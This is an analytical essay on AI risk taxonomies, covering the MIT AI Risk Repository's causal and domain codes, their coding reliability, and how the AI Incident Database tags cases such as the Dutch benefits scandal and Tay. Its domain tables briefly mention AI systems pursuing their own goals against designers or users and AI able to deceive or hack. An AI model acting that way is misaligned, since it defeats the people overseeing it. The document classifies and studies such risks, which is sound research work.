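| Facet | Value | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
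| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| | Other | 24% | 25% |

The "Other" category grew on all three facets. In 2026 it accounts for a fifth of the entity codes, a quarter of the timing codes and nearly a third of the intent codes.

Each figure looks tolerable by itself, but many users will want all three answers for a risk. Of the 27 combinations, eight contain no "Other". Slattery and colleagues give the share of coded entries in each:

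| | Human, intentional | Human, unintentional | AI, intentional | AI, unintentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 2% | 3% | under 2% | 2% |
| Post-deployment | 18% | 4% | 5% | 14% |

The seven exact figures add up to 48 percent, and the eighth cell adds less than 2 points. So about half of the coded entries have a complete causal profile, and the rest are coded "Other" at least once. The corresponding cells in the 2024 paper also add up to about half.

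That is slightly higher than the separate facets would predict. If "Other" codes were independent across facets, 42 percent of entries (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75) would have complete profiles. The actual share is higher because entries that are vague on one facet tend to be vague on the others. About 8 percent are "Other" on all three, compared with the 1.5 percent (0.20 × 0.30 × 0.25) that independence would predict.

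These shares exclude entries that the team could not code at all. In 2024 it coded 668 of the 777 entries for cause. It discarded 43 because they did not fit its definition of risk, and another 65 contained too little information to code. Counting those 65 as incomplete lowers the share of complete profiles in the first version from 48 to about 44 percent.

Much of this comes from the source material. One entry describes how an AI system might infringe people's privacy through the data it collects, how it processes them or what it concludes. Some of those infringements would be deliberate and some would not, so the team coded the intent as "Other". The team coded risks as their authors presented them instead of splitting entries that combine several.

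The complete profiles are also concentrated in two of the eight combinations, which account for 32 of the 48 percentage points. These are people doing harm on purpose after deployment and AI systems doing harm unintentionally after deployment, which a single list would probably call "misuse" and "accidents". The three facets therefore largely reproduce two familiar headings, but they also make it possible to find exceptions, such as careless developers or AI systems that deceive on purpose.

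Entity and intent are clearly dependent. The codes "human" and "intentional" occur together in about 23 percent of coded entries, compared with 13 percent (0.38 × 0.35) if they were independent. Some of this presumably reflects the world, since criminals use AI to reach their goals. But some of it may come from the way people write about AI. Slattery and colleagues point out that authors often hold developers ultimately responsible for a biased system, yet write that "the model generates" the biased output. The coders follow the wording and mark the entity as AI. A human's carelessness is then coded as an AI system's error, which lowers the count of human accidents and raises the count of AI ones.

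For the same reason, the fall in AI-caused risks from 51 to 42 percent is hard to interpret. Researchers may now blame people more, or the newer frameworks may simply word their headings differently. These shares are a poor basis for choosing safeguards, and the 2024 paper warns that reducing many of the risks attributed to AI requires people to act differently.

### One coder for each risk

One author extracted each risk and another coded it, discussing it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce errors and subjective bias. They have not tested whether outside coders would choose the same values, so the repository has no agreement measure comparable to the kappa values for IBM's defect types. They did check agreement when choosing documents, though deciding whether a paper contains a risk taxonomy is much easier than deciding whether a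 risk is intentional. The two screeners agreed on 21 of 23 trial articles and on all of the full texts they both assessed, which were a tenth of the total.

The team names two things the facets oversimplify, and coders seem likely to disagree about both. One is the interaction between people and AI systems. If a doctor accepts a program's wrong diagnosis without checking it, the program made the error and the doctor didn't catch it. One coder might choose "AI", another "human" and a third "Other", each with good reason.

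The other is continuous retraining, in which developers keep training a system that people already use. A new fault then enters after one version is deployed and before the next one is. Landwehr and colleagues had a separate value, "maintenance", for flaws that enter this way. Slattery and colleagues suggest that several stages might represent timing better than two, although more stages would create more boundaries for coders to disagree about.

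Two coders would have to agree on the intent of 73 percent of entries to reach a kappa of 0.6, the threshold for "good" in the guidelines that El Emam and Wieczorek adopted. If they assigned intent at random in the 2026 proportions, they would agree on 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335, or about 34 percent of entries, so a kappa of 0.6 requires agreement of 0.335 + 0.6 × 0.665 = 0.734. The same calculation gives 74 percent for entity and 79 percent for timing.

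Even coders who reached all three thresholds might often disagree about a risk's whole profile. If disagreements on the three facets were independent, the coders would assign the same three values to only 43 percent of entries (0.73 × 0.74 × 0.79 = 0.43). The real figure would probably be higher, because disagreements tend to cluster on the vaguest entries. But a claim such as "18 percent of risks are human, intentional and post-deployment" depends on all three judgements, so a reliability test should measure agreement on whole profiles as well as on each facet.

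## Harm domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository and their dependence on intent

The repository's Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains of hazard and harm. It works as a fourth facet alongside the three causal facets, which do not record what harm a risk involves. For example, an entry coded as human, intentional and post-deployment could be about a forged video, a stolen password or a nerve agent.

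Slattery and colleagues added a list of harms to the three causal facets because causes alone are too broad to be very useful. A hospital that knows it should watch for "unintentional, post-deployment" risks still doesn't know what to look for. They meant the list to cover only what results from a risk, but the definitions of some domains also specify a cause, usually intent, so the list partly repeats the causal facets.

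### A list made for language models

The Domain Taxonomy started from a scheme in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The scheme sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards (such as leaks of private data), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and damage to the environment, jobs and equality. The researchers collected the risks in workshops with colleagues, then searched the literature for any they had missed. Slattery and colleagues chose this scheme because it was among the most comprehensive they found, the researchers had revised it several times, and the paper and its companion papers were among the most cited in the collection.

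Some of the six names describe a harm, but "malicious uses" describes a motive and "human-computer interaction" describes a setting. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier version of the scheme that helps explain why. It gave each area a "mechanism" and a set of "types of harm", and the areas differ mainly in their mechanisms. Privacy violations, for instance, appear in two areas. They count as information hazards when a model reveals private data it was trained on, and as human-computer interaction harms when a chatbot exploits a user's trust to get private information. Material harm also appears twice, under discrimination and under misinformation.

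Grouping risks by mechanism suited Weidinger and colleagues' aim of helping developers reduce risks. They argued that the origin of a risk may point to a remedy. For example, if a model leaks private data because the data was in its training set, developers can remove it from the set. Weidinger and colleagues added that origin is an imperfect guide, since other measures may also work. But grouping by mechanism meant that the scheme already sorted risks partly by cause when Slattery and colleagues adopted it to sort them by consequence.

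The team adapted it much as it had adapted Yampolskiy's grid. One author coded 100 entries with the six areas and looked at what didn't fit. The most common misfits were technical failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and problems of competition and governance. The team added a seventh domain for the technical failures and new subdomains for the rest. The same author then coded another 100 entries, and finally the remaining 577. The seven domains, with their shares of the coded entries in 2026, are:

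1. Discrimination & toxicity (14%)
2. Privacy & security (13%)
3. Misinformation (5%)
4. Malicious actors & misuse (16%)
5. Human-computer interaction (7%)
6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms (19%)
7. AI system safety, failures & limitations (26%)

The second version of the list gave lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a human operator, their own subdomain among the technical failures. The final version puts them in domain 4, under cyberattacks and weapons. This move reflects a changed view of what causes the harm, which is the same in both versions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that such a weapon could malfunction and cause unintended harm, but they mostly attribute the risk to deliberate human decisions.

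### Intentions, abilities and behaviour in one list

Five subdomains show how the list mixes principles. The codes below come from the paper, and the name of 7.1 is shortened.

| Subdomain | What it covers | What makes an entry belong there |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 False or misleading information | AI systems that inadvertently produce or spread falsehoods | Nobody meant to deceive |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale | People who use AI to manipulate politics, opinion or behaviour | Somebody meant to manipulate |
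| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | People who use AI to make or use weapons, including malicious software | Somebody wanted a weapon or its effects |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Systems that act against what their designers or users want | How the system behaves |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | AI systems that can deceive, persuade, hack or help to build weapons | What the system is able to do |

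Suppose a chatbot gives thousands of voters the wrong date for an election. The case belongs in 3.1 if the model made a mistake, but in 4.1 if a political operative set up the chatbot to mislead them. The voters miss the election either way, so a researcher who wants every entry about voters misled by AI has to search two domains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explicitly defines domain 4 as intentional misuse by bad actors.

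This division comes from the DeepMind scheme. Its misinformation area covers falsehoods produced "without malicious intent of the user", and it puts disinformation under malicious uses. Weidinger and colleagues also note that telling whether someone generated a false story as entertainment or as propaganda may require knowing the person's intent, and that finding this out may be impossible or may invade the person's privacy.

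Misinformation and disinformation are still arguably worth separating, because they call for different remedies. Weidinger and colleagues suggest countering misinformation with models that look up facts and cite their sources. Their main remedy for disinformation is to limit who can use a model and monitor what people do with it. A better model would not stop a political operative from spreading disinformation, and might even write more convincing lies.

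The repository puts deliberate and accidental falsehoods in separate subdomains, although its intent facet already covers this distinction. If it had a single subdomain for false information, a user could filter it by intent and get the same two groups. The repository treats privacy differently. Subdomain 2.1 includes both accidental leaks and deliberate attempts to extract personal data. The repository separates deliberate privacy violations from accidental ones only when the deliberate ones are large, as with mass surveillance, which goes to subdomain 4.1.

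"Dangerous capabilities" (7.2) is a problem for a different reason, because an ability is not yet a harm. The team created 7.2 late in the process by splitting 7.1, which had missed the real distinction between what AI systems do and what they are able to do. Under the definition of 7.2, an ability might lead to harm through malicious people, AI systems with conflicting goals, or a system failure. Harms of the first kind belong in domain 4, and harms of the second kind belong in 7.1.

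A model's ability to guide someone through making a nerve agent belongs in subdomain 7.2, a terrorist's use of that ability in 4.2, and an attempt by the system to use the weapon for its own ends in 7.1. An entry that reads only "AI could help create chemical weapons" fits at least the first two. This is another case of mixed-principle overlap, since the three subdomains are defined by different criteria and can all apply to the same weapon. Moving causes into their own facets should have removed this overlap, but it remained because the list of harms still contained causes.

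### Two rules for entries that fit twice

When an entry fitted more than one value, the coders chose "Other" in the Causal Taxonomy and the single most relevant subdomain in the Domain Taxonomy.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains are not mutually exclusive. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which is relevant to both Misinformation and Malicious actors & misuse. A coder still has to pick one, presumably Malicious actors & misuse (subdomain 4.1) in most cases.

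Both rules discard information, but "Other" at least shows that something prevented a clear answer, while the domain rule leaves no such sign. In the finished database, an entry on disinformation that a coder nearly put under Misinformation looks the same as an entry on censorship that fitted nowhere else. Users cannot count the borderline cases or find out which subdomains coders most often had to choose between.

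The rule also affects the totals. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 5 percent of entries. Human-computer interaction has 7 percent, and subdomain 4.1 alone has 6 percent. If coders had put about a third of the entries in 4.1 under Misinformation instead, it would no longer be the smallest domain.

Figures for how many frameworks cover each harm have the same weakness. Slattery and colleagues find that 47 percent of the documents cover Misinformation, the lowest share of any domain. A framework that discusses AI-generated falsehoods only as a form of deliberate misuse would probably not count towards that figure. This may have happened to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which has entries in all three subdomains of domain 4 but none in Misinformation (domain 3).

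The team could fix much of this by adding a column for the second most relevant code. The main codes would still add up to 100 percent, and users could see how often an entry nearly received a different code. This would add little work, since the coders must already compare the candidates to decide which is most relevant.

### Testing whether the facets are independent

We can check the causal facets against each other before adding the domains. In 2026, coders marked 38 percent of entries as human, 35 percent as intentional and 62 percent as post-deployment. If the facets were statistically independent, the share of entries with all three values would be 0.38 × 0.35 × 0.62, or about 8 percent. The actual share is 18 percent. Here is the same calculation for all four combinations of a clear entity and a clear intent after deployment:

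| Post-deployment entries | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 8% | 18% |
| Human, unintentional | 8% | 4% |
| AI, intentional | 9% | 5% |
| AI, unintentional | 9% | 14% |

Two combinations are much more common than independence predicts, and the other two are about half as common.

The link between entity and intent explains about 6 of the 10 extra percentage points for deliberate human harm. Across all stages, about 23 percent of entries are both "human" and "intentional". If timing were unrelated to that pair, about 14 percent of all entries (0.23 × 0.62) would also be post-deployment. The other 4 points arise because authors place deliberate human harm after deployment more often than they do other risks.

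The entity and intent facets partly repeat each other. The table's four combinations make up 41 percent of the database. For these entries, always guessing "intentional" would be right 56 percent of the time (23 of the 41 percentage points). Guessing "intentional" for humans and "unintentional" for AI systems would be right 78 percent of the time (32 of the 41).

The same test works for the domains. For each subdomain, we can take the most common value on a causal facet as the guess, then weight the results by the size of the subdomain. The published percentages are rounded, so the results are approximate:

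| Facet | Correct guesses without the subdomain | Correct guesses with the subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | 35% | 64% |
| Entity | 42% | 68% |
| Timing | 62% | 65% |

Knowing the harm almost doubles the rate of correct guesses about intent and also helps a lot with entity. It barely helps with timing, because "post-deployment" is the most common value in most subdomains, so it would usually be the guess even without knowing the harm.

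Intent is easiest to guess in domain 4, which covers malicious actors. Between 68 and 77 percent of the entries in each of its three subdomains are both human and intentional, compared with 23 percent in the whole database. Slattery and colleagues note that intentional risks are also common among attacks on AI systems and dangerous capabilities, and read the whole pattern as a sign of "significant awareness and concern" about people manipulating AI for harm or advantage. But a domain for malicious actors would contain mostly intentional entries whatever the level of concern. Their reading may be right for attacks on AI systems, since the definition of that subdomain doesn't require intent.

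An entry's domain predicts its intent better than the reverse. Domain 4, "malicious actors", contains only about half of the entries coded as human and intentional. About another fifth are in subdomain 2.2, which covers attacks on AI systems, and many of the rest concern economic and political power. Domain 4 is therefore narrower than its name suggests. Readers who want every deliberate human harm can find them by filtering on entity and intent instead of domain.

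That filter will miss some entries too, because the codes don't always match the definitions. Domain 4 requires intent, but between 11 and 17 percent of entries in each of its subdomains have the intent code "Other", which means the intent was unclear or mixed. In 3.1, which covers inadvertent falsehoods, 9 percent of entries are coded as intentional. Some of these codes may be mistakes, but some probably reflect sources that mentioned malicious use without describing anyone's purpose.

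Subdomain 7.2 also covers a narrower range of risks in the data than in its definition. The definition includes harm by malicious people who use an AI system's abilities, but only 1 percent of the entries are coded as intentional human acts, while two-thirds are coded as intentional acts by an AI system. Coders probably put misuse by malicious people in domain 4 because of the rule that each risk goes in its most relevant subdomain, which left 7.2 mainly with AI systems that use their abilities for their own ends.

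Among post-deployment entries with a clear entity and intent, 18 of the 22 human-caused ones (about 82 percent) are intentional. These figures count descriptions of risks, so they don't show that people who harm others with AI usually do so on purpose. Careless use may be more common in practice but get less attention from people who write risk frameworks.

The DeepMind scheme also affects the result twice, because it supplied the first version of the domain list and the team then used that list to code DeepMind's own three frameworks. The 2021 and 2022 frameworks cover the same 13 subdomains. When their entries on disinformation fall under malicious use, the match partly reflects one group's decision about where to put them.

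### Where intent still adds information

The intent facet is still useful. Even with the subdomain known, about 36 percent of guesses about intent would be wrong, and users often want the exceptions. For example, coders marked 78 percent of the entries on unfair discrimination as unintentional and only 2 percent as intentional. An investigator looking for companies that discriminate on purpose could not find that 2 percent from the subdomain alone.

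Subdomain 6.1, on power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits, is the best case for keeping the intent facet. Its entries are 35 percent intentional, 33 percent unintentional and 31 percent "Other", so knowing the subdomain barely helps to guess intent. The facet separates accounts of people who set out to gain power from accounts in which power or wealth builds up as a side effect. These call for different responses, since a law against using AI to silence critics would do little for people who can't afford the technology.

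Slattery and colleagues suggest that when a subdomain has mixed causes, either researchers disagree about the risk or the risk is more complex than others. A simpler explanation for 6.1 may be that the heading covers two risks. In an early version of the list, it was just "unfair distribution of benefits". The final version adds the concentration of power, including governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance. Censorship is normally deliberate, but unequal access often isn't. In the DeepMind scheme, for example, people in poor or remote areas miss out because they lack fast internet connections or computing power. If this explains the even split, the intent facet separates two risks that the team combined when it widened the subdomain.

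The intent facet adds more information in some subdomains than in others. In domain 4, it adds little because the definition already mostly determines intent. In 6.1, it adds information for nearly every entry whose source is clear enough to code. The overall figure of 64 percent averages over these differences, so a decision to drop the facet to save work is better made by looking at each subdomain separately.

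### Codes that changed places

Citing subdomains by number can cause confusion. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page reverses the two numbers. A company that reports having "addressed risk 4.2" could therefore mean that it has dealt with either malicious software or fake invoices.

The mistake would be hard to notice in a merged spreadsheet. Suppose an analyst takes the subdomain names from the web page and matches them to the paper's figures by subdomain code. The two subdomains each contain about 5 percent of entries, so their shares of entries would look right even after the swap. But the swap would distort the document figures. In the paper, 60 percent of documents mention cyberattacks and weapons and 37 percent mention fraud. The merged table would assign the 60 percent to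 fraud, making it look like one of the most widely discussed risks in the field.

Citing the name along with the number prevents this. For example, one passage in the paper labels attacks on AI systems 2.1, the code for privacy, but the full name appears beside the code, so a reader can spot and correct the mistake.

The number of subdomains has also changed. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, labels its cases with the Domain Taxonomy, but its description of the scheme lists 23 subdomains instead of 24. The missing one is probably 7.6, on risks from several AI systems interacting, which does not appear in early versions of the taxonomy. If so, cases labelled with the older list could not have received that code, so a count of zero for 7.6 would not mean that no such incidents occurred.

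## Tagging real incidents with several taxonomies

The AI Incident Database lets several groups tag the same events with their own taxonomies, so we can compare what different sets of facets record about one case. Its editors collect news articles, legal allegations and other public reports, and group those about the same event under a numbered incident. They accept alleged harms and near misses that involve an AI system. By September 2026, the incident numbers had almost reached 1,700. Recent entries include a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife, and a medical transcription tool that reportedly added false drug use to an Australian patient's record.

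The AI Incident Database currently has three taxonomies. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes harms. Another, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), describes technical causes. The third combines MIT's Causal and Domain Taxonomies. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, each contributor is responsible for its own taxonomy, so nobody has to make the three sets of tags consistent.

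| Taxonomy | Main facets | Who tags | Incidents tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Type of harm, whether it happened, basis of unequal harm, sector | Two annotators per incident | 214 |
| GMF | Goal of the system, technology, technical failure | Machine learning specialists | 188 |
| MIT | Entity, intent, timing, domain, subdomain | A language model | 988 |

The first two counts come from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The database held just over 750 incidents at the time, so human annotators had tagged less than 30 percent of them with either taxonomy.

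### Harm that happened and harm that might have

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four things for an AI harm: an entity that suffers it, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The crash of a driverless train into a wall in Delhi in 2017 doesn't count, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. The death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018 does count, because the car's software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

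Annotators then record whether the harm is tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, or intangible, such as discrimination. They also record whether the harm happened. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an "issue", because the same fault could plausibly hurt someone another time.

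When CSET tags the database, it applies the second facet only to tangible harms. Its researchers found that press reports often lack the detail to tell whether an intangible harm occurred or only could have. So whether one facet applies depends on the value of the other, as in the fault scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, where intent does not apply to a fault caused by a cosmic ray.

Annotators also disagree more often about intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football match in October 2020 where an AI-controlled camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might argue that the referee or the fans suffered distress. Tighter definitions can't fully settle such disagreements, because people have different ideas of what counts as harm.

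CSET, which developed and applied the taxonomy between June 2022 and June 2024, tried to control the variation. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a process in which two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the results, and a random selection gets a further quality check. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate the variation, though they don't give a figure. The database has a separate page for one annotator, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. If both annotators' original tags survive, someone could still calculate a kappa to measure their agreement.

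### Marking a guess as a guess

GMF annotators have a harder task because journalists rarely know why an AI system failed. Pittaras and McGregor propose in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* that annotators infer the cause step by step and mark how sure they are.

In one worked example, an annotator tags an incident in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator first takes the system's goal, "Translation", from the report, then looks up earlier translation incidents, such as Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". The annotator uses those cases, the report and expert knowledge to pick likely technologies, including "Neural Network", and then likely failures, here "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". The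 press coverage helped because it mentioned that Facebook had recently switched to neural translation and that Arabic has many dialects.

Each tag is either "known", if the annotator is almost certain of it, or "potential", if it is only probable. The annotator attaches the passage that supports the tag and can add a comment explaining the choice. In the first 41 incidents, 49 percent of the tags were known and 51 percent potential. Annotators can give an incident several failure causes, so they don't have to choose between causes that worked together. On average, an incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 failure causes.

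Annotators are more certain about goals than about causes. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists only three potential goals, each for a single incident. Annotators tagged convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, as a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in 39. They tagged "Distributional Bias" as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25.

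This handles missing information better than MIT's "Other". An annotator who suspects a shortage of training data can record the suspicion, and a cautious user can filter it out. The user would lose this information if the annotator had to choose between a firm answer and a catch-all like "Other".

However, this method can bias later analysis of the tags. Annotators infer the technology from past incidents with the same goal, and the failure from past incidents with the same goal and technology. If early annotators blame limited training data for several translation errors, later annotators who see those tags become more likely to do the same. An analyst may then conclude that translation systems suffer from limited training data, when some of that pattern comes from the tagging workflow. Analysts can reduce this bias by using only known tags, although earlier cases may also have influenced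 how certain annotators felt.

GMF is also of little use when nothing technical went wrong. The licence-plate reader in Kansas, for example, presumably worked as its makers intended. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this limit for deepfakes and other malicious uses, and suggest leaving such cases out of GMF, which would exclude many incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines 499 incidents and classifies them separately by the harm, the failure behind it and the people harmed. Most of the incidents stemmed from how people used the systems, and most harmed somebody other than the user. Neither GMF nor the MIT taxonomies have a facet for the harmed party, so their tags alone could not have produced the second finding.

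### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. The model treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. The authority stopped the families' payments, which pushed thousands into debt, and the government resigned in January 2021.

All three taxonomies cover the case. The CSET and MIT tags on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* page and in another copy of the entry include the following:

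| Taxonomy | Facet | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm (annotator's note) | Financial harm and intangible harm |
| CSET | Basis of unequal harm | Nation of origin, citizenship, immigrant status |
| CSET | Sector | Public administration |
| MIT | Subdomain | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| MIT | Entity | Other |
| MIT | Intent | Unintentional |
| MIT | Timing | Post-deployment |

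Both sets of tags identify discrimination, and the CSET tags also record whom it affected. The MIT tags omit the financial loss, because the model that assigned them had to choose one subdomain from the older list of 23, none of which is solely for financial loss. A search of the MIT tags for people whom an AI system had pushed into debt would therefore miss the best-known case in Europe.

The intent tag is debatable for the same reason as the TENEX password flaw. The authority presumably didn't mean to accuse innocent parents, but somebody may well have chosen nationality as a risk factor on purpose. When CSET annotators record the basis of the harm, they can note that nationality mattered without judging intent.

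"Other" is a reasonable value for entity, since the algorithm flagged families and officials acted on the flags, but a user learns very little from it. Another example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release in 2016 after internet users taught it to. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page lists the entity as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional", although people had deliberately provoked the messages. An older CSET scheme classified failures by kind, with three values: a badly specified goal, poor robustness to unusual inputs, and too little monitoring or control. CSET's annotators chose all three for Tay, which keeps every plausible cause but no longer separates Tay from other failures by kind.

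In the Dutch case, GMF annotators could easily determine the goal, because the reports describe a search for fraud. The technology is much less clear, because CSET's note mentions only a "self-learning black box algorithm" and the database lists the developer as unknown.

Some basic facts are uncertain too. The database dates the incident to September 2018, but one of its articles says the false accusations began in 2013, and another describes a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012. One article gives a figure of 26,000 families, and another gives more than 20,000 parents. Paeth and colleagues also note that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.

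Readers also cannot tell from press reports how much the algorithm mattered, because they would need to know what officials would have done without it. According to the database's description, the accusations were "in part" due to the algorithm, which is probably as precise as outsiders can be.

A less obvious problem is that two of the six articles attached to the incident describe a different system, a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam that the consulting firm Accenture originally developed. A person would probably notice this, but a careless human or machine could fill in the missing developer from the wrong article. The incident has become a bundled item because of how editors grouped the reports.

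### The MIT facets applied to events

The MIT tags behave quite differently on incidents than on the repository's entries. "Other" almost disappears:

| Facet | "Other" among repository entries, 2026 | "Other" among incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | 20% | 0.8% |
| Intent | 30% | 1.2% |
| Timing | 25% | 0.8% |

The incident shares come from the counts on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. Part of the explanation must be that an event is more specific than a heading such as "privacy risks". A real leak happened at a particular time and was either intentional or not. But the Dutch and Tay cases show that much doubt can remain even about real events. The language model may also give firm answers where a human coder would have written "Other", and the counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

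Timing barely distinguishes these incidents, since 958 of the 988 (97 percent) are post-deployment and only 22 are pre-deployment. Hoffmann and Frase expected a shortage of pre-deployment incidents because companies seldom publish what goes wrong during development. The facet therefore reflects what reaches the press more than when AI systems go wrong.

Oddly, the model tagged at least 30 percent of the intentional incidents as caused by AI. It tagged 416 incidents as intentional, but only 281 as caused by humans and 8 as "Other". Even if all 289 of those were intentional, the other 127 intentional incidents must have been tagged "AI".

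When a person uses AI to deceive someone, the language model often seems to label the AI as the cause. This is more plausible than AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own in so many cases. An expert raised this confusion between agents and tools when the MIT team was revising its Causal Taxonomy. Anyone who uses the filter "human and intentional" to count incidents caused by malicious people would miss the mislabeled ones.

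The incidents are also distributed across domains differently from the repository's entries. The five largest domains account for 948 incidents. The other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harms, account for 40 incidents, or 4 percent, but 26 percent of the repository's entries. Job losses and growing dependence on chatbots develop gradually and rarely give journalists a single event to report, so the gap doesn't show that researchers worry too much about these harms.

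### Thirteen severity scores for each incident

The language model's tags come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which Simon Mylius developed to process reports faster than people can. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property, although policymakers would probably want to know about these. A fatal car crash would most likely fall under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", together with harmless malfunctions. Mylius therefore added a severity scale based on CSET's categories.

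In the 2025 version, the tool queried a language model twice for each incident. The first query produced a summary, a structured list of harms and the MIT tags. In the second, the model rated the severity of each harm using only that list. Mylius withheld the original articles because their commentary had led to misclassifications. This keeps dramatic journalism from affecting the scores, but the model can't properly score a harm it missed in the first query. The tool also stored a short justification for every decision and a rating of whether the reports contained enough information.

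The scale started with ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, differential treatment and privacy infringement. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page now lists thirteen, adding psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each incident receives a score for each type, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

This handles overlapping categories much better than forcing a choice between them. The Dutch case can score high on both financial loss and differential treatment, so it will appear in a search for either. The totals overlap, as in any scheme that allows several harm tags. Mylius also warns that the levels are not equivalent across categories. A "3" for property damage is not necessarily as bad as a "3" for harm to democratic norms, so an average of the thirteen scores would have no clear meaning.

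The lowest level, "Negligible", covers both trivial harm and no reported harm of that type. A user therefore can't tell how often AI incidents involve a small financial loss, because those cases are grouped with incidents that have no reported financial loss.

The MIT team states two further limits. People submit reports voluntarily, so the sample is biased to some degree. The scale also rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Environmental damage can also build up this way. Data centres use electricity and water all year, but this use is not a single incident, and in an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.

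### How well experts and models agree

The tracker's makers say their tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Their website still listed an article on this as forthcoming in early November 2026, but they have published a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, including at least one from each MIT domain. They used only the raw reports and the same instructions as the language models. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a tag for each rating. The team compared eight language models with these agreed tags, and used the reviewers' level of agreement before the discussion as the human baseline.

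For severity, the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The two experts reached only 0.31 across ten types of harm, which is "fair" on the scale the team used. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56 ("moderate"), on each system's risk level under the EU AI Act, which runs from minimal to unacceptable.

The claim that the tool matches experts on severity is weaker than it sounds because the experts themselves often disagreed. Mylius's earlier spot checks also suggested that about 20 percent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that ratings varied more in categories that depend on wording than in those that can be counted.

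With their original instructions, several models met or exceeded the human baseline on severity, domain and the causal facets. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the baseline missed it by about one incident in ten. The models did much worse on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, the same model matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy.

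The comparison favors the models because the team compared each model with the consensus, but compared each expert with another fallible expert. Suppose a tag has two possible values, each expert picks the right one 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68 percent of incidents. If their discussion always produces the right answer, a model that is right only 68 percent of the time will match the human baseline, although it makes more mistakes than either expert. The gap between the experts' agreement and their accuracy would shrink if they tended to make the same mistakes. A fairer test would also score a third expert, who took no part in the discussion, against the consensus.

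The result for the causal facets needs similar caution. The team pooled entity, intent and timing into 30 ratings and reported the share of exact matches, without correcting for chance agreement. Two coders who assigned values at random, in the proportions found in the database, would match on 94 percent of timing tags, 58 percent of entity tags and 50 percent of intent tags, or 67 percent overall. The ten incidents may have had a different mix, but timing probably made up a third of the score and was almost impossible to get wrong. Separate kappas for entity and intent would be more informative.

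The team acknowledges that the sample is small. For domains, subdomains and EU risk levels, one incident changes the share of exact matches by 10 percentage points. The team also developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents it used to evaluate them, so the final result may partly reflect a good fit to those cases. It plans a larger study and will keep some incidents aside for testing. The pilot did not include the three newest types of harm.

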